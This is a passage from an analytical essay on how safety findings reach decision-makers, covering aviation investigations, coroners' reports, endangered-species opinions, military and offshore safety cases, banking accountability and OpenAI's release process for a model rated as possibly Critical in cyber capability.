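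The FAA, which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, had years of data on the danger of a midair collision near Reagan National Airport (DCA). According to the investigators' analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month from October 2021 to December 2024. A computer system designed to flag risky events produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of these events as a near collision.

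The absence of a collision in those 39 months, despite about 15,200 close encounters (390 a month), should not have been reassuring. If collisions happened at random about once every 13 months, there would still be a 5% chance (e^−3) of seeing none in 39 months. The airport's much longer history suggested a lower rate. Still, moving a helicopter route costs far less than losing an airliner, so even a small probability of collision would have justified the move under the cost-loss rule.

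The controllers in the airport's tower had reached the same conclusion. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or closing that stretch of Route 4, and made further proposals in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not acted. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because that term applied to ground movements and was not in the chart's specification.

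Route 4 formally had owners, because FAA rules made regional directors responsible for approving helicopter routes and reviewing them every year. But the agency could not produce records of any annual review of the Washington chart. The directors had the authority to act, but apparently nobody held them accountable for using it.

Other organisations could have acted but did not know enough. The Army did not collect flight data that would have shown that its helicopters were flying too high, and the jet's operator had no access to the FAA's figures on close encounters. One helicopter operator changed its procedures once it learned that its aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners.

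On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing Route 4 near the airport whenever planes were using runway 33 or taking off from its opposite end. Three days later the FAA went further and removed that section of the route from its charts. Controllers had proposed a similar change for years without success or explanation. The difference is some evidence that a formal recommendation is more likely to be acted on when the recipient has a duty to reply, but the comparison is weak because by March the accident had happened and the FAA had already restricted helicopter flights.

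Shortly before the crash, the FAA had also fulfilled a duty to reply to a safety recommendation without changing its position. The NTSB had long wanted more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024 the FAA refused to extend its requirements, replying that the current ones "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety". That recommendation concerned air tours and other small passenger operators, so accepting it would not have put the equipment in the jet. The NTSB still counted the FAA's failure to implement the board's earlier advice, including on ADS-B In, among the accident's contributing factors.

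The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists 50 new recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and 13 to the Army and the military's aviation policy board. The 90-day deadline binds only the transport secretary, so it does not cover those 13.

### Coroners' reports

In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a risk of further deaths while investigating a death must report it to any person or organisation that may have the power to act. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* explains that reporting has been a duty since 2013 and was optional before then. Recipients have 56 days to say what they have done or will do, or why they propose no action. The coroner does not have to recommend a remedy, so a recipient can answer without accepting or rejecting one.

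Many recipients seem not to have answered at all. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of reports on patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots, found replies from 51% of health service bodies, 29% of government bodies and 19% of professional bodies. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, which covers 219 deaths, found that fewer than half of recipients had replied or had a reply published. A tracking project at King's College London, cited by Patient Safety Learning, counted reports instead of recipients and found that 28% of reports had received no reply and 14% had received only some of the replies due.

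The Chief Coroner now publishes the names of organisations that miss the deadline, and the lists have become shorter. The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) shows 25 reports without a full set of replies for almost all of 2024, then 12, 9 and 3 for successive half-years. In ten of the first 25, the missing reply was from the Ministry of Justice or its prison and probation service. Neither appears on any later list, so this one ministry accounts for a good part of the improvement.

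The two lists for replies due in the year to December 2025 contain 21 reports in total. Coroners issued 654 reports in 2025, according to *Coroners statistics 2025*, which suggests that about 3% went unanswered. Naming organisations probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 28%. Coroners' offices confirm each entry before publication, so the lists leave out reports that were answered late, while researchers working from a public website count a reply as missing if nobody uploaded it. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) notes that 16 reports from 2024 still lacked at least one reply when the Chief Coroner published her latest annual report.

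An organisation may also reply with very little substance. Baker and colleagues examined 210 replies to reports on deaths related to mental health between 2010 and 2020. According to *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, they found that organisations gave generic answers, cited policies that would not have prevented the death, and blamed somebody else.

Nobody is responsible for rejecting a form-letter reply to a coroner's Prevention of Future Death (PFD) report. The Chief Coroner, quoted by Clyde & Co, considers it right that coroners can take no further steps, because they "are judges, not regulators". She has also stopped categorising the reports, and her *Update on categorisation of Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* leaves it to government departments and other bodies to learn from them. The NTSB, however, judges every reply to its recommendations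 and can keep a recommendation open for years. Recipients also refuse some of these, but they cannot end the matter with a form letter.

### Wildlife opinions and the power to stop

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to fund, approve or carry out anything likely to jeopardise a protected species or destroy its critical habitat. An agency planning a project consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. Most consultations stay informal and end when the service agrees that the project is unlikely to harm the species. Otherwise the service begins a formal consultation and writes a "biological opinion".

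The conservation lawyer Ya-Wei Li described the later steps in testimony published by House Natural Resources Committee Democrats. The service has 135 days to finish its opinion. If it finds jeopardy, it must suggest "reasonable and prudent alternatives", such as conservation measures, that would let the project avoid jeopardy. In the rare cases where none exist, the project's backers can ask a special committee for an exemption.

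The Supreme Court enforced the prohibition strictly in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had almost finished the Tellico Dam when biologists discovered that it would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. Congress had spent more than $100 million on the dam, but the court stopped the project because it read the Endangered Species Act as protecting species "whatever the cost".

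Congress responded within months by creating the exemption committee, often called the God Squad because it can permit an extinction. To exempt a project, five of the committee's seven members, most of whom are senior federal officials, must agree that the project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of saving the species. The committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico dam in January 1979, concluding that it was a poor investment even counting only the cost of finishing it. Congress then exempted the dam in a spending bill, and the valley flooded that year.

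Tellico also shows that a binding finding can rest on incomplete evidence. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and in 2025 a group led by the ichthyologist Thomas Near argued that the fish was never a separate species.

Formally, a biological opinion is advice, and the agency that receives it makes the final decision. *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) explains why few agencies treat it that way. Ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon had sued over an opinion that required higher water levels in two reservoirs to protect two species of fish. The Supreme Court found that these opinions have a "powerful coercive effect". An agency that follows one gets legal protection if its project kills some protected animals, but if it departs from the opinion, it risks losing in court and exposes its staff to penalties. The court also let the ranchers sue, so the services that write these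 opinions can face lawsuits for being too strict as well as too lenient.

The committee rarely used its power for decades, granting exemptions for a Wyoming dam in 1979 and some Oregon timber sales in 1992. On 31 March 2026 it voted unanimously for a much broader exemption, covering the oil and gas industry's activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The National Marine Fisheries Service had issued an opinion on those activities in 2025, which environmental groups were already challenging in court as inadequate. The committee's meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to the campaign page *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026).

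On 25 June a federal judge dismissed the environmental groups' lawsuit as moot because of the exemption (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). Jones (2026), in *Gulf Energy Development Ruling Raises Risks*, points out that the ruling did not settle whether the opinion had assessed the harm properly. So the exemption lifted the restrictions and ended a court's examination of the evidence behind them. House Democrats have introduced a bill to reverse the exemption.

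An override of this kind meets the theory's requirement that identifiable officials take responsibility for going ahead. Whether they weigh the finding seriously depends on their incentives. In 1979 the committee included members of an administration with little enthusiasm for Tellico, while in 2026 its members belonged to an administration that wanted more drilling.

Other changes may weaken the consultations themselves. In November 2025 the administration proposed rules that would narrow the effects the services must consider. Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* (2026) warns that the government's changes to the Act could expose hundreds of species to greater threats from industry and development. A Senate bill would also alter consultations on energy and infrastructure, and Law360's *Species Protections May Differ By State Under Senate Bill* says protections could then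 vary by state.

### Why no project stopped

A jeopardy finding can block a dam, but the Fish and Wildlife Service rarely made one between 2008 and 2015. Malcom and Li (2015) examined the agency's consultations from those years in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*. According to a summary by the law firm Nossaman, there were 81,461 informal consultations and 6,829 formal ones. Only two of these roughly 88,000 consultations ended in a jeopardy finding, and none stopped a project. The median informal consultation took 13 days and the median formal one 62 days, well under the legal limit.

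Both authors worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, and presented the results as evidence against the claim that the Act stifles development. The results have two very different explanations.

Agencies and developers may have adjusted their projects beforehand. A road builder who knows that the service can block a road has good reason to move it away from a nesting site before asking, or to accept a biologist's suggestion during the informal stage. If the threat of a veto always worked, the service would never have to block a project. *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, a published letter by critics of the study, made a similar argument when it objected that the data did not show economic impacts. A developer who gives up half a site to win approval bears a cost, but the project still counts as one that went ahead.

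The other explanation is that the service avoided adverse findings. Li raised this himself in Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (2015), where he asked why the service had "virtually ceased finding that any projects threaten a species' survival". Biologists who expect a political fight over a jeopardy finding can settle for modest conservation measures and declare the remaining harm tolerable.

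The number of stopped projects can't show which of the two explanations is right, because it would be close to zero under either. Data from the other wildlife agency, the National Marine Fisheries Service, provide better evidence. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) analysed all 24,893 consultations that the service recorded from 2000 to 2017. In 21% of them, the agency proposing the project had misjudged its effects relative to the service's conclusion, usually by underestimating them. In 22 consultations, the proposing agency expected no harm to a species that the service thought the project would jeopardise.

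So project planners do not reliably remove the danger before they consult, and at least one service has been willing to say so. This weakens the idea that early adjustment explains everything, but it does not prove that the Fish and Wildlife Service was timid, because the marine service deals with different species, including salmon that depend on the same rivers as large dams and irrigation schemes. Both explanations are probably partly true. The speed of the informal consultations suggests that most concerned minor projects, where there was little danger for planners to remove or for the service to avoid finding.

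### What binding force costs

The most familiar complaint about legally required findings is that they cause delay, but findings with more legal force do not always take longer. The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, although they cannot stop a project. Formal wildlife consultations can stop a project, and they typically took about two months. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because agencies write full impact statements only for their largest projects. Litigation also explains some of the difference. An agency can lose a case for overlooking something, so it has a reason to write about everything, and the statement for the Utah railway ran to some 3,600 pages. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and page limits for impact statements.

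Pressure on the people who write the findings is a more serious problem, and it does increase with legal force. If one word in an opinion can hold up a billion-dollar project, its backers have a strong reason to influence whoever chooses the word, whereas they would gain little by altering a report that everyone may ignore. In 2005 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, surveyed Fish and Wildlife Service scientists. Of the respondents whose work involved endangered species findings, 44% said that someone had directed them, for non-scientific reasons, to refrain from findings that would protect a species. Only about 30% of the scientists replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but even half of that 44% would be a lot.

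A Californian case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an assessment has been softened. In July 2019 biologists at the National Marine Fisheries Service drafted an opinion that a federal plan to send more water to farms would jeopardise an endangered salmon. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials withdrew the draft and brought in a new team. The final opinion, issued that October, found no jeopardy. Officials said they had improved the plan in the meantime, which is what the consultation is meant to achieve.

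Binding findings can stop fewer dangerous projects than advisory ones if analysts soften their findings under pressure. Suppose 100 projects are dangerous and honest analysts would identify them all. If the findings are advisory and decision-makers heed 30% of them, 30 dangerous projects are stopped. Binding findings stop more than that only if pressure removes less than 70% of the adverse findings. If it removes 90%, they stop ten projects.

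Softening also makes favourable findings less informative. With s at 90%, the analysts clear 990 projects, of which 90 are dangerous. A cleared project then has a 9% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 10% chance before assessment. Under the advisory system, people could see which 70 dangerous projects had gone ahead against advice. Analysts' independence therefore matters more when findings are binding than when they are advisory, though lawsuits from both sides, which *Bennett v. Spear* allows, give the wildlife agencies some reason to keep to the evidence.

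Easy recommendations may inflate the NTSB's long-run acceptance rate of just over 80%, and the Government Accountability Office's rate too. But the 197 open recommendations with unacceptable responses suggest that the NTSB also asks for many things regulators do not want to do. A better test of its influence would be how often regulators adopt its expensive recommendations. The FAA's three refusals over air tours are a poor sign, but its answer on ADS-B In may turn out to be more encouraging. At the hearing into the Washington collision, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring the equipment in the busy airspace where aircraft must already broadcast their positions.

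## Safety cases and the person who signs for the risk

In a safety case, the organisation that wants to carry out a hazardous activity must explain why the activity is acceptably safe, and somebody else decides whether the explanation is good enough. This reverses the roles when a coroner or the US transport board reports a danger, where an outsider makes the finding and the organisation running the risk only has to answer it. In Britain, nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft all need safety cases, and AI developers have recently borrowed the method.

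### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim. Suppose the operator of an oil platform claims that a gas compressor poses a tolerable risk to the crew. The writers divide this into smaller claims, for example that a large leak is unlikely, that detectors would shut off the gas, and that the crew could escape a fire. They support each one with evidence, such as inspection records or evacuation drill times.

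In the argument, the writers explain why the evidence supports the claim. A daylight evacuation drill shows little about escape at night through smoke unless they can explain why the result would still hold. A reviewer can therefore accept all the evidence and still reject the case. The reviewer can also point to a hazard the writers left out.

British law does not require an operator to remove all risk. The risk must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the operator must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the notation of the cost-loss rule, the operator must act when

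k × p × L > C,

where k is greater than 1 and L covers harm to everybody, including workers and the public. The law does not fix k. If it were 3, a 5% chance of losing 1,000 million would justify spending up to 150 million, compared with 50 million under the ordinary rule. And because L includes other people's losses, an operator cannot refuse a precaution on the ground that most of the damage would fall on someone else.

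Until 1974, British safety law consisted mainly of detailed rules for particular industries, which officials wrote in response to accidents. The rules could not keep up with new technology, and a company could obey all of them while ignoring a hazard that none of them covered. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals instead, and safety cases spread as a way for companies to show they had met those goals.

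The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, explains in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that operators write the safety case because they understand the system. An operator also controls the equipment and the budget, so the people who discover a hazard while writing the case work for the organisation that can remove it. But that organisation also gains the most from a favourable conclusion, so someone outside it usually has to accept the case.

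### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and the disaster killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The manager of a neighbouring platform consulted the company's office ashore while that platform kept sending oil into a pipeline it shared with Piper Alpha.

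Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. He argued that the people directly affected by a failure should organise safety, and that a safety case was how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". He also wanted the safety case to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. The government put his scheme into law in 1992.

Operating an offshore installation without an accepted safety case is an offence, according to *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance on enforcing a later version of the rules. The operator or owner must also run a scheme in which independent specialists verify critical equipment. The specialists have no duties under the regulations, so the operator cannot pass its responsibility to them.

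No fire or explosion on a British installation since 1992 has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. If such disasters happened at random once every 25 years on average, the chance of none in 34 years would be e^(−34/25), or about 26%, even if safety cases had no effect. Gas leaks would provide a better test because they are much more frequent, though companies also changed their equipment after Piper Alpha for other reasons, and those changes could have reduced leaks too.

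### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated the wider causes for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded in its executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot air duct. The duct could reach about 400°C, and its compartment had no fire suppression system. The manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. A duct on another Nimrod ruptured in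 November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

By then the Ministry of Defence had almost finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Regulations had required one for military aircraft since September 2002, and work on this one ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

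BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, then assessed the remaining hazards itself and wrongly classified H73 as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

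If the project team and QinetiQ had each independently had an 80% chance of noticing the gaps, the chance of both missing them would have been 0.2², or 4%. But neither really checked, so the second signature made the safety case more convincing without reducing the risk. Each could also assume that another expert had done the reading, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

Those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the aircraft had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of that time, and the RAF had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, were best placed to notice the change, but they had no part in writing the safety case and few knew it existed.

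The hazard did have a formal owner. The project team's leader, an RAF group captain, held delegated authority for the fleet's airworthiness and could have refused to sign. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* recounts Haddon-Cave's criticism that the group captain let other matters distract him. His head of air vehicle handed the project "wholesale" to a civilian safety manager who was too inexperienced to run it. The safety manager realised he had overlooked important matters but did not tell his superiors.

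Their superiors were under pressure to save money. In 2000 the head of defence logistics had announced a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) quotes a former senior officer who remembered that ambitious officers once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 had to be on top of their budgets. Haddon-Cave also found that the ministry had so many committees and rules that it was hard to work out who was accountable for what. So the group captain had the authority to act, but his organisation mainly held people to account for their budgets.

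Missing ownership is only part of the explanation. Nobody had properly assessed the Nimrod's duct, whereas the Louvre's auditors had described the balcony clearly. Even an attentive chief who received only the finished safety case would have read that the risk was tolerable. Requiring a safety case before an aircraft could fly would not have helped either, because the ministry would have accepted the Nimrod's.

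Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. He recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, keep them short and involve the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove the aircraft was safe. After the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a railway inspector had already told another inquiry under Cullen that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

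### Duty holders

The government set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and gave named officers, called duty holders, personal legal responsibility for risks to life from military flying. The Authority's *RA 1020* describes three levels. The head of each service is its senior duty holder and appoints operating duty holders, who are two-star officers such as air vice-marshals, and delivery duty holders, who usually command an air station. The Authority must endorse these appointments, and candidates need experience of supervising flying.

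An operating duty holder owns the safety case for each type of aircraft under their responsibility. If a duty holder finds a risk that is not demonstrably tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, the rules call for an end to routine flying. Duty holders answer to the defence secretary through their own chain, and ordinary commanders may not try to influence their safety decisions. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1210 Issue 9*, a risk that could cause wide public concern goes to at least the head of the service, and the defence secretary should also hear about it.

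The system also covers disputes about money. If a budget decision would make flying unsafe, the duty holder records an objection, which stays visible in the planning process while it stands. Budget planners can overrule it, but a named person of at least two-star rank must own that decision, and it "cannot oblige" the duty holder to accept the risk. Budget planners have a reason to take the objection seriously because the duty holder can now stop the flights, which immediately deprives the service of the aircraft. Previously, they might have faced no consequences for refusing money for a repair until an accident happened.

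In wartime, a duty holder has less power to stop flying. An operational commander can order a flight outside the limits in the safety case, but must justify the decision and take responsibility for the extra risk. Under the rules, 72 hours is the longest reasonable period for such an exception in most circumstances. A duty holder who disagrees can take the matter as far as the chief of the defence staff.

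Two cases suggest that duty holders find it easier to stop flying when the aircraft matter less. In April 2014 the RAF paused all air cadet gliding because it could not show that the gliders were airworthy, and it later retired its motor gliders. By contrast, the RAF continued routine training in its Tornado front-line bombers without a collision warning system, which the Ministry of Defence had been considering since the 1990s. In July 2012 two Tornados collided over the Moray Firth in Scotland, killing three airmen, and military investigators listed the lack of such a system as a contributory factor.

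By the time an aircraft enters service, the duty holder may have little choice but to accept a design flaw or ground the fleet. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RI 2026 05* (2026) therefore requires aircraft programme directors to take the duty holders' safety course, so that they deal with problems earlier.

### Senior managers in banks

British financial regulation also moved towards personal accountability after a disaster. By 2013, regulators had fined only one executive over the near-collapse of the bank HBOS in 2008. A parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could escape blame by pointing to collective decisions or claiming ignorance. The Senior Managers Regime began for banks in March 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks,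 and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

Firms need a regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager. They must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities and a map showing how all the managers' responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken those steps, but the government moved the burden of proof to the regulators before that rule took effect.

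In April 2018 the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, SABIS, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that SABIS was ready. He had relied too heavily on SABIS's own assurances, much as the Nimrod team had relied on BAE's, but in TSB's case a regulator could identify who had been responsible for asking for better evidence.

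The regulators have published only a handful of penalties under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over his attempt to identify a whistleblower. The low number, like the record of wildlife opinions that never stopped a project, has two possible explanations. The threat of a penalty may have improved managers' behaviour, or the regulators may find it difficult to prove that someone's steps were unreasonable.

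The government and both regulators now want to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). They consulted in July 2025 and settled a first set of changes in April 2026. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to statements of responsibilities, criminal record checks and the 12-week rule, which lets someone stand in for an absent senior manager without approval. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that most of the changes took effect on 24 April and that some firms wanted the 12-week rule relaxed further. A longer period helps a firm that is recruiting, but it also leaves the area without a regulator-approved person in charge for longer.

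HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also sets out plans to shorten the three-month deadline for regulators to decide on applications. Larger changes need new legislation. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) found widespread support for simplifying the regime, but not for losing its benefits.

### Objections to personal accountability

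Critics expect managers who fear punishment to protect themselves with paperwork. Managers who may have to prove that they took reasonable steps have good reason to commission reports and keep minutes, whether or not these reduce the risk. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were often long partly to justify consultants' invoices and to look impressive. But the Nimrod's paperwork built up when accountability was unclear, so personal liability is evidently not the only cause. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable", provided that auditors examined the argument instead of checking only that the firm had followed the process.

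A more serious objection is that accountability can make people reluctant to record bad news. Suppose a manager has no money for a repair and faces a 2% chance of an accident. After an accident, the penalty is £500,000 if investigators find that the manager had recorded the hazard and £100,000 if they find no record. Recording the hazard therefore raises the expected penalty from £2,000 to £10,000, which gives the manager a financial reason not to do it.

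Regulators can reverse this incentive. If recording the hazard and referring it to someone with the money to fix it is a full defence, the expected penalty for writing it down falls to zero, while the expected penalty for staying silent remains £2,000. The test of reasonable steps partly does this, because a manager who should have looked for a problem cannot use ignorance of it as a defence. The duty holders' right to put a budget objection on record has a similar effect. Neither helps much if colleagues punish the person who speaks up. Haddon-Cave recommended a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes safely but remain answerable for reckless ones.

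Blame may also fall on people who never had the budget to fix the problem. TSB's former chief information officer was the only executive the regulators fined over the failed migration, although they also fined the bank £48.65 million. One answer is to name a more senior owner. Haddon-Cave took this approach when he criticised ten individuals over the Nimrod, including the safety manager and the two four-star officers who had run defence logistics during the cuts. But a more senior owner has less time to read about each hazard and may sign whatever subordinates provide. The duty-holder system deals with this by giving ownership of the risk to officers close to the flying and letting them refuse a risk that others won't pay to reduce.

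### Does naming a person change what happens?

Most evidence about the Senior Managers Regime comes from the people it covers. In a PRA evaluation published in December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator that answer. Even sincere managers may find it easier to notice that their meetings are more careful than to judge whether the bank is safer.

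Research on auditors comes closer to testing the effect of naming the person responsible. Britain began requiring the partner in charge of a company's audit to sign the report in their own name for financial years starting from April 2008. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that, after the change, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation and auditors issued more qualified opinions, which state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. The financial crisis was affecting company accounts at the same time, but they found similar results when they compared British companies with others in Europe.

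When the United States began requiring audit firms to disclose the partner's name in 2017, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no consistent improvement. American partners did not have to sign the report personally, and they already faced a greater risk of lawsuits. Disclosing a name may therefore add little where people are already answerable or do not have to sign.

Laboratory experiments suggest that the timing of accountability matters too. In a 1999 review of this research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they know before making up their minds that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they do not know. People who learn this only after deciding tend to defend their decision. A manager who takes over a finished safety case and has to sign it the same afternoon is closer to the second group.

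The experiment with AI agents and sepsis patients also suggests that naming someone helps more when that person has authority. The regime for financial firms came in stages, covering banks in 2016, insurers in December 2018 and most other firms a year later. Researchers could therefore compare rule-breaking in firms already under the regime with rule-breaking in firms not yet under it.

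## From an AI capability evaluation to a company's decision

At most AI developers, the people who test a model, the people who interpret the results and the people who decide on its release all work for the same company. The Nimrod's safety case had a similar weakness, because the ministry that wanted the aircraft to fly also judged whether it was safe. AI developers try to compensate for this lack of independence with frontier safety frameworks. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to a model that might have reached the framework's highest danger level. OpenAI published enough for outsiders to follow the finding from test to release.

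### How a test result reaches OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a more serious Critical threshold. A model that reaches High would make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

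In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Staff first run automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They treat the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because better tools or prompts might improve its performance. They then write a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can conclude whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write another report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards,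 or find them insufficient.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. The leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The group's recommendation is therefore close to an advisory finding. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and to publish its own reasons for major releases, but its leadership has no duty to answer the group when overruling it. The thresholds look more like preconditions, because a model is not allowed to go ahead without sufficient safeguards, but the same leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version,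 objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally omit the required level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

The chief executive has two of the three things that make someone a risk owner: the authority to stop a release and the budget to pay for safeguards. The third, accountability, is weaker because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a delay would cost the company $2 billion and prevent a possible loss of $500 billion, of which the company could bear at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. The delay is worthwhile for society once the probability of the loss passes 0.4%, but for the company only once it passes 2%. If the probability were between those figures, a chief executive who considered only the company would not delay the release.

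The board could correct this if its members looked beyond the company's own losses. They have some reason to because, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the safety committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying in the United States and another in the European Union, whereas British military rules put a named officer in charge. The framework refers readers to the older policy for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and OpenAI (2026) described that policy as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

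### Astra, from warning to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of testing and expert advice, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model called Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower.

The words "cannot rule out" meant that anyone who thought the model was less dangerous had to show it. OpenAI took another 26 days to confirm the rating. If it had waited until then to act, its staff would have spent those weeks training and using Astra under weaker controls.

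OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

The framework goes further and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version specifies controls only for High capability. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the text dated from 2023. So OpenAI had to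 work out what the Critical standard required when it already had a model that might need to meet it.

Whether OpenAI broke its own rule is arguable. It could reply that Astra had no confirmed Critical rating until 1 September, by which time stricter controls were in place, or that the controls it announced on 7 August were the missing standard. A critic could answer that the rule requires a halt to development, and OpenAI halted only part of it. The framework does not settle the matter because it does not define what counts as specifying a standard, so in practice the people whom the rule was supposed to restrain also decided what it meant.

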